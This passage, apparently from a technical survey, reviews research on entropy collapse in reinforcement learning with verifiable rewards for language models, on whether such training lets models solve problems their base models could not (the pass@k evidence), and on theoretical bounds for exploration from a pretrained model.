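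The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it stops unlikely tokens in wrong answers from losing more probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows both effects in mathematics training. Jin and colleagues also found that loosening the lower limit to 0.72 made the collapse worse and tightening it to 0.88 made it milder.

But clipping cannot be the whole cause. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single update per batch, so clipping never applied, and entropy still fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps.

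Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that limit updates on the few tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these tokens, about 0.02% of all tokens, out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-covariance tokens in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities.

On Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.8% with plain GRPO, 47.2% with clip-higher, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. On AIME 2024, KL-Cov scored 36.8% and GRPO scored 21.8%. The differences were much smaller on the 7B model, where the averages ranged from 38.6% to 40.6%. Cui and colleagues describe improvements on all benchmarks, but in their own results Clip-Cov scored slightly below GRPO on AMC, a set of competition problems, at both model sizes.

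The traditional remedy is to add an entropy term, α·H, to the training objective to reward high entropy. The coefficient α is difficult to set. Cui and colleagues found that 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other baselines.

A likely reason is that the entropy bonus pushes up entropy at every token, including those where only one continuation makes sense. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* attributes most of the useful learning to a small minority of high-entropy tokens, and in its discussion favours clip-higher over an entropy bonus.

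*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy as a signal of exploratory reasoning and adds an entropy term to the advantage. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, this slightly worsened the collapse in entropy, possibly because it pushes the model harder towards whichever token it happened to choose at an uncertain point.

**Entropy targets and schedules.** Instead of a fixed α, training can adjust the pressure as it goes:

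- Adaptive regularisation applies the entropy term only when entropy is below a target. The coefficient goes up by a fixed amount at each step spent below the target and down at each step spent above it.
- Entropy-guided reweighting changes how much positive-advantage tokens count. Their weight falls by 0.05 when entropy is below the target and otherwise rises by 0.05, within a range from 0 to 1.
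- A staged schedule ignores positive-advantage tokens for the first half of training, then raises their weight steadily from 0 to 1.
- Xu and colleagues balance each batch. If the updates that reduce entropy outweigh those that increase it by three to one, the method halves the former and multiplies the latter by 1.5, which makes them equal.

Xu and colleagues report that their method had the most stable entropy and the best overall accuracy of those they tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B-Base.

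Jin and colleagues compared many of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and Minerva Math. Every method below the first two rows used four updates per batch.

| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Mean accuracy of one answer | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
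| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Adaptive regularisation, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Staged schedule | 0.330 | 44.9% | 72.0% |
| Entropy added to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| Positive-advantage tokens only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
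| Negative-advantage tokens only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Final entropy varies by a factor of about 60, but accuracy stays between 42.3% and 45.7%. Keeping entropy high did little to improve single-attempt accuracy. The large gains that Cui and colleagues saw on a 32B model may depend on its size, as they suggest.

Choosing the tokens by covariance also made little difference to accuracy. When Jin and colleagues dropped the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov but chose them at random from those with positive advantages, accuracy was almost the same, at 44.9%, though pass@64 was lower, at 73.1%.

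Clip-Cov has worked well in one setting and badly in another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which Clip-Cov kept a tool-using agent's entropy in a band that fell slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, after earlier attempts to control entropy had failed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026), a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH-500 within 400 steps, as its answers ran on to the length limit and stopped giving a final result in the required format. By then nearly all its rollouts were failing, so there was little reward signal left to help it recover.

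### Testing the covariance formula

Two tests of the covariance formula seem to contradict each other. Jin and colleagues recorded covariance and entropy change throughout several runs and found only weak correlations between them. Yu and colleagues compared saved checkpoints from 11 runs and found that covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 out of 44 cases. The predicted sizes were also close, with a median error of 12.7%, which is stronger evidence because the direction may be easy to guess if entropy nearly always falls.

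The two studies tested different parts of the argument. Yu and colleagues calculated the covariance from measured changes in the logits between checkpoints, across the whole vocabulary. This tests the calculus in the three-step derivation, which should hold for any small enough change. Jin and colleagues used advantages instead of measured logit changes. That also tests whether a token's advantage predicts how its logit will move, and it seems to predict this poorly.

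Jin and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from the optimiser. The theory assumes plain gradient steps, while language model training normally uses AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients. Shared weights probably contribute too, since an update for one token also changes the logits of others. The covariance formula is therefore a reasonable way to account for entropy changes after the fact, but it is much less reliable for forecasting them from rewards alone. The worked example above is best read as showing a tendency.

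The formula also fails to predict how entropy changes under random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with coin-flip rewards unrelated to correctness. On average, such a reward gives every option an advantage of zero, so the covariance is zero and the formula predicts no change in entropy. But the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

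Part of the explanation is that the formula keeps only effects proportional to the step size. When those cancel out, effects proportional to the square of the step size determine how entropy changes. For a choice between two options, Chen and colleagues calculate that random updates reduce entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability of up to 82%, and increase it above that. A 50–50 policy is already at maximum entropy, so any change lowers it, whereas a very lopsided policy has much more room to become even than to become more lopsided. The formula also leaves out clipping, which removes some updates and, in these experiments, was enough to turn a rise in entropy into a fall.

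### Whether entropy measures exploration

Entropy is a good measure of variation in a model's answers. In Jin and colleagues' runs, it had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the share of distinct word sequences in those answers. But total entropy can't show whether that variation helps the model find solutions.

Yu and colleagues show why by splitting the entropy of complete answers into three parts:

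H(answer) = H(right or wrong) + P(right)·H(answer, given right) + P(wrong)·H(answer, given wrong)

The first part is uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, and the other two are variety among right answers and among wrong ones. A fall in the total could come from any of them. The worked example makes this concrete if training continues until 1% of answers are wrong:

| | Before training | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
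|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Ratio of the correct strategies | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of correct strategies | 1.89 | 1.65 | 1.89 |

Entropy falls substantially under both the natural and the ordinary gradient. The model stops making mistakes in both cases, but under the ordinary gradient it also loses about 13% of its effective number of strategies.

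In real models, entropy seems to fall partly because wrong answers are removed and partly because useful variety is lost. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using six training methods. Wrong answers had higher entropy per token than right answers to the same questions, and the difference was statistically significant in 10 of 12 comparisons. Removing wrong answers would therefore reduce entropy without losing useful variety. But when they grouped correct solutions by strategy, with people checking the grouping, every trained model they could assess had lost some variety. The models kept between 84% and 99.9% of their effective number of strategies.

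Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made Qwen2.5-Math-7B assign higher probabilities to its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and narrowed the gap between the two. Part of the fall in entropy therefore reflected unjustified confidence.

The random-reward experiments give further reason not to equate lower entropy with progress, since concentrating probability on a few answers helps only if those answers are right. Without clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often became more accurate on MATH-500 as its entropy rose. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a stronger model, improved with clipping, which lowers entropy. It also improved without clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before the updates became unstable and its accuracy crashed. On a harder training set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving.

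It is still unclear why random rewards help. One earlier explanation was that clipping amplifies answers the model has memorised. Chen and colleagues calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping, which makes that explanation unlikely. They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to models that are already mostly right. This can explain why strong models have steadier runs, but it does not explain why accuracy goes up, because the average push on correct answers in their analysis is exactly zero.

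The best evidence that entropy reflects exploration comes from measures that allow many attempts. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* compares entropy with pass@32 using several correlation measures and concludes that the entropy changes caused by clipping reflect genuine exploration. The comparison of training methods above fits this view at low entropy, since the three runs that finished below 0.02 nats had a pass@64 between 67.7% and 71.3%, while all the other trained models in the table scored at least 72%.

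An experiment on training data supports the same conclusion. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 616 similar problems, and its entropy ended at 0.024 nats, compared with 0.118 when it was trained on the full set of about 17,000. The model trained on the smaller set had slightly higher accuracy on a single answer (45.1% against 44.1%) but lower pass@64 (69.6% against 74.4%).

Yu and colleagues saw a similar contrast with GTPO, a training method that drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. With the 3B model, GTPO was less than three points behind GRPO on MATH-500 when each model gave its single most likely answer. At pass@64 it scored 85.6%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 92.8% for the base model. (Whether such losses mean that training makes some problems unsolvable is a question about coverage at large k.)

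Above that very low range, more entropy did not reliably help. Clip-higher finished with more than twice the entropy of Clip-Cov but a lower pass@64. The relationship can even change sign between models. On IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, the rank correlation between entropy and single-answer accuracy was 0.63 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cui and colleagues, whose methods were designed to preserve entropy, likewise found no relationship between the level they maintained and accuracy.

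These comparisons have limited precision. Yu and colleagues used one random seed and one model family. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a single problem changes a model's pass@64 on that test by more than three percentage points. The results suggest that a policy with almost no entropy finds fewer solutions over many attempts, but they don't support treating higher entropy as better exploration above that range.

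Entropy is an even worse guide to information-seeking. A model that always starts a hard problem by trying small cases, then picks its method based on the results, might have almost no entropy when it decides to try them. That step could still be the most informative one in the answer.

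## Whether training reaches solutions the base model could not

RLVR usually raises accuracy on a single attempt. The model might learn to solve problems that were beyond it, or training might only sharpen it, raising the probability of correct answers that the base model could already produce. To tell these apart, researchers give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. If training only sharpens, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows, because its rarer correct answers eventually turn up.

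Shao and colleagues saw signs of sharpening when they trained DeepSeekMath in 2024, but they tested only one model on two mathematics benchmarks. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across many models, which started a debate about what models can learn from RLVR.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after RLVR, using the same prompts and sampling settings for both. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The RLVR versions of these models were trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers. They also tested models for coding and for mathematics problems that include pictures.

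Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy result. They therefore drew a larger number n (up to 1,024), counted the c correct answers and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one answer in four is correct, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models caught up and generally overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Models trained with DAPO or another recipe, Oat-Zero, initially led by up to nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, but their base models eventually passed them too.

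In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

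Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on new problems rose by about three points while pass@256 fell by more than four. On MATH-500, however, all six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model, by at most six problems out of 500.

They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

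Yue and colleagues also use perplexity as evidence. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over an answer's tokens, so a lower value means a more probable answer. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the base model's own more probable answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contained this reasoning. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves because it comes from only two problems and because averaging over tokens can hide an improbable but decisive step. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only 1.4%.

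More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, where its accuracy was above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, the researchers removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. Among the remaining hard problems, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model for four of six.

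It is hard to judge whether the base model could already solve a problem, because it can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps. In one published example, about the possessions of a town's residents, the base model's final equation is right, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so the answer is correct.

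Coding offers a cleaner test, because passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues saw much the same trends there.

Lower entropy explains only part of the trained model's lower pass@k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the score stayed below the base model's.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's full solutions, had a different effect from RLVR. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the base model at every k tested. But the distilled model learned from long solutions by a much larger model, while the RLVR model learned only from its own answers and a check of whether each was correct.

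### Problems gained and lost

An average can stay the same while the problems behind it change. In the revised version of their paper, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sort problems into four groups:

- **Kept:** both models solve the problem at least once.
- **Gained:** only the trained model solves it.
- **Lost:** only the base model solves it.
- **Never solved:** neither model does.

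The table gives their counts across mathematics, coding, science, logic and factual questions. Most models had between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per problem, but OLMo had 256, on mathematics only.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
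| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. Chance moves some problems between groups, since a problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts may or may not show up as solved. But if training had changed nothing, chance should produce about as many gains as losses, not 48 gains and 175 losses.

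ProRL is the most interesting case. Its developers trained it for unusually long, used several methods to keep entropy up, and reported that it had learned tasks its base model could not do. (The base model here was already a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.) Wu and colleagues retested an earlier version, ProRL-1.5B-v1, on some of those tasks with far more attempts:

| Task | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts | Base, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
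|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

Training made success on hard graph colouring go from rare to nearly certain, but the base model could already solve every problem. ProRL kept a lead on Boxnet and the 20-vertex graphs, but lost ground on family relationships and counting legs, even though it was far more accurate on a single attempt.

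Some of ProRL's original advantage came from formatting. It had learned the expected format by training on these kinds of tasks, while the base model often wrote a fraction or a list in a form the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues cleaned up such answers before scoring them. They suggest the remaining gains may come from more reliable formatting or from combining steps that the base model could do separately but rarely got right together.

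The wording of ProRL's solutions also became less predictable after training, but its final answers became more alike. Average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

Some gains disappeared as training continued. In a DAPO run on the same 1.5B base model, Wu and colleagues counted 13 problems gained and 22 lost at step 30 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. By step 300, they counted 5 gained and 61 lost.

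They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one large mathematics dataset, once with supervised training on worked solutions and once with reinforcement learning using DAPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% and the supervised model 36.0%. With 256 attempts (pass@256), the supervised model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and the DAPO model 55.2%. Compared with the base model, the supervised model gained 28 problems and lost 18, while the DAPO model gained 12 and lost 34. DAPO raised pass@256 on both years of AIME but lowered it on the other four benchmarks.

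### Learning a puzzle from no successes

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, give the clearest example of a model going from failure to success through training. They used Manufactoria, an online game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Solutions to the original game survived only as images. They invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have been in any model's training data. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, a factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

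Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored zero on this family even at pass@128. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, made no progress because there were no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. They gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct.
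2. They switched to the pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

The extra help was therefore partial credit and 742 training puzzles of the same kind. Partial credit seems to have made full solutions common enough for the pass/fail reward to work. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts per puzzle, so the 450 slow steps produced about 346,000 programs. If even one in a thousand was correct, there were about 350 successes to reinforce.

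Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were related to the target family. Sun and colleagues tried two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Training on one that involved matching patterns, as the target family did, led to near-complete success on the target, while training on one about comparing numbers did not. On a harder family, even partial credit left the rate of full solutions at zero.

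Sharpening does not seem a useful description of this result, since the model went from no observed successes to solving the whole family of puzzles. It is less clear whether the strategy was new. Sun and colleagues argue that the puzzles need unusual reasoning because the language has so few operations. But the prompt explains the language in full, and checking a sequence one symbol at a time is a standard programming idea, so the model may have learned to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar language.

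Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate practice on skills such as rotating containers and gravity. This time they used only the pass/fail reward, because the model could already solve some of the easy problems. After training, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills in ways it had not practised, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems with qualitatively different motion, such as perfectly repeating paths.

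### Agents that can search

A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, but an agent that answers questions by searching may have to find one fact before it can look up the next. For example, it has to find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality. More attempts do not help much if each allows only one search.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pass@(k,T), the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts with at most T rounds of interaction each. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions using GRPO, and another on example searches for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds per attempt when it could search.

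| Type of problem | Base | GRPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, GRPO gained five problems and lost one. The base model was slightly ahead with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the GRPO model overtook it at around four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found.

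GRPO had very little guidance here, since the reward was 1 for an exact match with the right answer and 0 otherwise, and there were no example solutions. However, the environment was easy to search because each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the relevant facts.

The gain over the base model is small enough to be due to chance. If each of the six problems that changed was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, the trained model gained three problems and lost three. Zhai and colleagues describe the new problems as beyond the base model "at any sampling budget", but they drew only 64 samples. A model with a 1% chance of success fails all 64 attempts more than half the time. They also conclude that GRPO mostly reweighted strategies the base model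 already used, which is close to sharpening.

The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. On dependent searches, GRPO solved nine problems that the supervised model missed, and missed only one that the supervised model solved. The supervised model had become repetitive. In 64 attempts per question, it averaged 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for GRPO. Wu and colleagues found the opposite ranking in mathematics, using a far larger set of worked solutions, so neither method preserves coverage in general.

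*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, reports larger gains. The team trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to search document collections and write answers. They scored each answer to a biomedical question from 0 to 1 by how many of the expected facts it contained, then measured max@k, the best score among k attempts. After three rounds of training, one attempt by the trained model matched the base model's best of eight, and the trained model's best of two beat the base model's best of 16.

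The team takes this as evidence that training did more than sharpen. But the team tested only up to k = 16, and the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. The best score can also rise because one report includes more facts, even if the base model sometimes found each of them in separate attempts.

A second test tracked individual training questions about obscure people, places and events. Of the questions that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once. The base model would have solved some of these itself in another 16 attempts. For example, if it had a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it would have a 72% chance of failing all of the first 16 attempts and a 28% chance of solving the question at least once in the next 16.

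The training behind *KARL* involved much more than a reward for good answers:

- The model wrote its own practice questions by searching the documents, using a few existing questions as examples.
- The team discarded questions that it always or never answered well, and raised the threshold for a good answer from 0.6 to 0.9 over three rounds of biomedical training.
- Models from OpenAI removed ambiguous questions and ones with wrong reference answers.
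- Each round used new questions written by the improved model.

The model had no solutions from a stronger model to copy. Even so, the selection kept training near the limit of what the model could do, where groups of answers contain both successes and failures.

### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, deal directly with groups of answers that all fail. Each of their three rounds has three steps:

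1. Make up to 256 attempts at each training problem and record how many it takes to get the first correct answer.
2. Choose ten problems that needed somewhat more than 32 attempts and ten that seem just out of reach at 256. Train the model on a teacher's solutions to these twenty.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, leaving in enough solvable ones to provide successes.

In tests on five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, curriculum training raised pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts, the curriculum-trained version solved 226. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, because the trained models failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

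Sixty teacher solutions per model is far fewer than distillation normally uses. If the result holds, a model may need only a few examples to start succeeding on a much wider set of problems. However, the comparison with plain RLVR does not separate the effect of the solutions from the effect of choosing the training problems.

The baseline scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scores 17.7% on MATH-500 with one attempt, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5%. Cai and colleagues also report 15.2% for an 8B model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, while Wu and colleagues measured 94% for an older and slightly smaller distilled model. Perhaps answers hit a length limit or lacked the expected format. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish answers and format them correctly, which would raise pass@256 without the model learning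 any new mathematics.

### What pass@k cannot show

Failing every attempt does not mean that a model has no chance of success. After n failures, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The studies above used very different numbers of attempts:

| Failed attempts | Success rate could still be as high as | Where this number appears |
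|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | *KARL* |
| 64 | 4.6% | Zhai and colleagues |
| 128 | 2.3% | Sun and colleagues |
| 256 | 1.2% | Cai and colleagues |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | Yue and colleagues, on AIME |
| 8,192 | 0.04% | Wu and colleagues, on mathematics |

These limits apply to one problem at a time. Consistent failure across a family of problems, as in Manufactoria, is stronger evidence that the average success rate is very low.

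In principle, the base model's success rate is never exactly zero, because softmax gives every token some probability. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that includes every problem with an answer short enough for the model to write, so training could not expand the boundary. But Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. An answer that depends on any other token then has no chance of being produced, even if the model gives it some probability.

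Guessing causes the opposite problem at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniformly random guesses would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192. Models do not guess uniformly, but the possibility of correct guesses makes it hard to interpret a 1.5B base model's score of 93.3% on AIME 2024 with 8,192 attempts per problem.

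Guessing can also make training look harmful. A base model whose answers vary more will get some problems right by luck, and a trained model that gives the same wrong answer every time will miss them. These problems would count as lost, although the base model could only guess at them. This could explain some of ProRL's losses on leg-counting problems or factual questions, but probably not its losses on coding. On one version of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained 10 problems and lost 21.

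Success at very large k is often useless in practice. If a model is right once in 10,000 attempts, a program that checks proofs or runs tests could find the correct answer, but the model would have to generate thousands of answers. Without a checker, a user has no way to pick it out, and taking the most common answer would almost certainly give a wrong one. Such rare successes are not much use for training either, because a group of 16 rollouts would contain a correct answer only 0.16% of the time.

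Sharpening can therefore produce an ability that is new for practical purposes. Suppose training multiplies the weight of every correct answer by w and rescales the probabilities so that they still add up to one. A base success rate of c becomes

w·c / (1 − c + w·c)

If the base model's success rate c is one in 100,000 and training multiplies the weight of correct answers by a factor w of 10,000, the success rate rises to about 9%. With 256 attempts, the base model would solve the problem 0.3% of the time and the trained model almost always. An experimenter would count the problem as newly solved, even though training did not change the relative probabilities of the correct answers. The ideal solution of the training objective in *KARL* is a reweighting of this kind in each round.

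Wu and colleagues prove that such a reweighting can never lower pass@k when it is applied separately to each problem. The losses they measured must therefore come from how training works in practice. Two likely causes are the limited number of training samples and the use of the same model weights for all problems. Sharpening does not have to reduce coverage, and some researchers have designed bonuses to preserve pass@k.

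How much sharpening can improve a model depends on the base model's coverage. Researchers can test this dependence more directly by changing the model's earlier training than by measuring pass@k, which only roughly estimates how many attempts the base model would need.

It also leaves out what a complete AI system can do with several answers. In one procedure from *KARL*, the model writes several answers independently, then reads them all, searches again if necessary and writes a final one. On questions about internal company notes, the final answer was better than all five of the originals 23.7% of the time, so a system can reach an answer that none of its samples contained. With 20 answers to combine, the trained model's average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.9 to 68.1. These results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. With the same procedure, the untrained model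 scored only 1.9 to 5.9 points lower than the trained one, depending on the benchmark.

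## How far a pretrained model replaces search

A policy that drew every token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 20-token answer with probability 50,000^−20, or about 10^−94. Even a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would total only about 4 × 10^26. By contrast, if a base model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 samples, about one in 625 groups of 16 rollouts will contain a correct answer. A run with 128 questions of this difficulty in each step would produce such a group about every five steps.

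Pretraining narrows the choice at each token. If the typical probability of each token in a given 20-token answer is 63%, the model produces that answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Real solutions are much longer, so any one of them is less likely, but many different texts lead to the same correct answer.

Drawing those 10,000 samples is still a search, which a better exploration method or a better base model might shorten. Most of the evidence on exploration methods is theoretical, but researchers have tested the effect of the base model directly by changing what it learned before reinforcement learning.

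### A lower bound on sampling

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much work an algorithm must do to find good answers when it starts from a base model. In their setup, training maximises

J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π, base model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the base model, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer y by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The coverage coefficient C compares this best policy with the base model:

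C = the largest value of (best policy's probability / base model's probability)

The maximum is over all questions and answers. C is roughly the number of samples one must draw from the base model to get a high reward by chance. It cannot exceed exp(Rmax/β), where Rmax is the largest possible reward, because no answer's probability grows by more than that factor.

The table shows how this works for a question that the base model gets right once in 10,000 attempts, when a correct answer receives a reward of 1.

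| β | exp(1/β) | C | Best policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 146 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 6,878 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 10,000 | over 99.99% |

If the penalty for moving away from the base model is large, even the best policy stays close to that model, so there is little to find through exploration. As the penalty shrinks, C approaches 10,000, which is one divided by the base model's success rate.

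The algorithm can use the model only as a "sampling oracle". It submits a question and receives a sampled answer, either from the base model (the weak oracle) or from any policy that training could produce (the strong oracle). It can then ask for the answer's reward. Foster and colleagues count samples as a measure of computation and reward queries as a measure of data. They prove that, even with the strong oracle,

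number of samples ≳ min{C, exp(Rmax/β)}

where ≳ means "at least, up to constant factors". This is a worst-case result. The proof uses a problem with one hidden answer that earns a high reward and that the base model rarely gives. An algorithm can sample from the base model until the answer appears, which takes about C attempts. Or it can try different policies in the hope that one makes the answer likely, but the number of policies to try grows exponentially with the number of features that describe an answer. The only other way out is to check a large share of all possible answers, which is hopeless for text.

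The proof assumes a linear-softmax policy:

π(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) × exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β)

Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d numbers, the features of answer y to question x, and training changes only their weights θ. This is like training only the last layer of a network. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning a deep network behaves similarly, but RLVR normally changes all the network's weights, which can change the features too. The bound is therefore a useful guide to language models, but it has not been proved for them.

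### Fewer reward queries, but not fewer samples

Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of reward queries. Online DPO, a simple method without it, samples two answers from the current policy, asks for both rewards and updates the policy. In the worst case it needs at least about min{C, exp(Rmax/β)} queries. XPO adds an exploration bonus to the training objective and needs on the order of

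d² × log(1/δ) / ε²

queries, where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. C does not appear in this formula.

The features reduce the number of reward queries the algorithm needs. If rewards depend linearly on 50 features, a modest number of well-chosen queries gives information about every answer, including those nobody has sampled. But the algorithm still has to find answers worth querying, and the lower bound on samples applies to that search.

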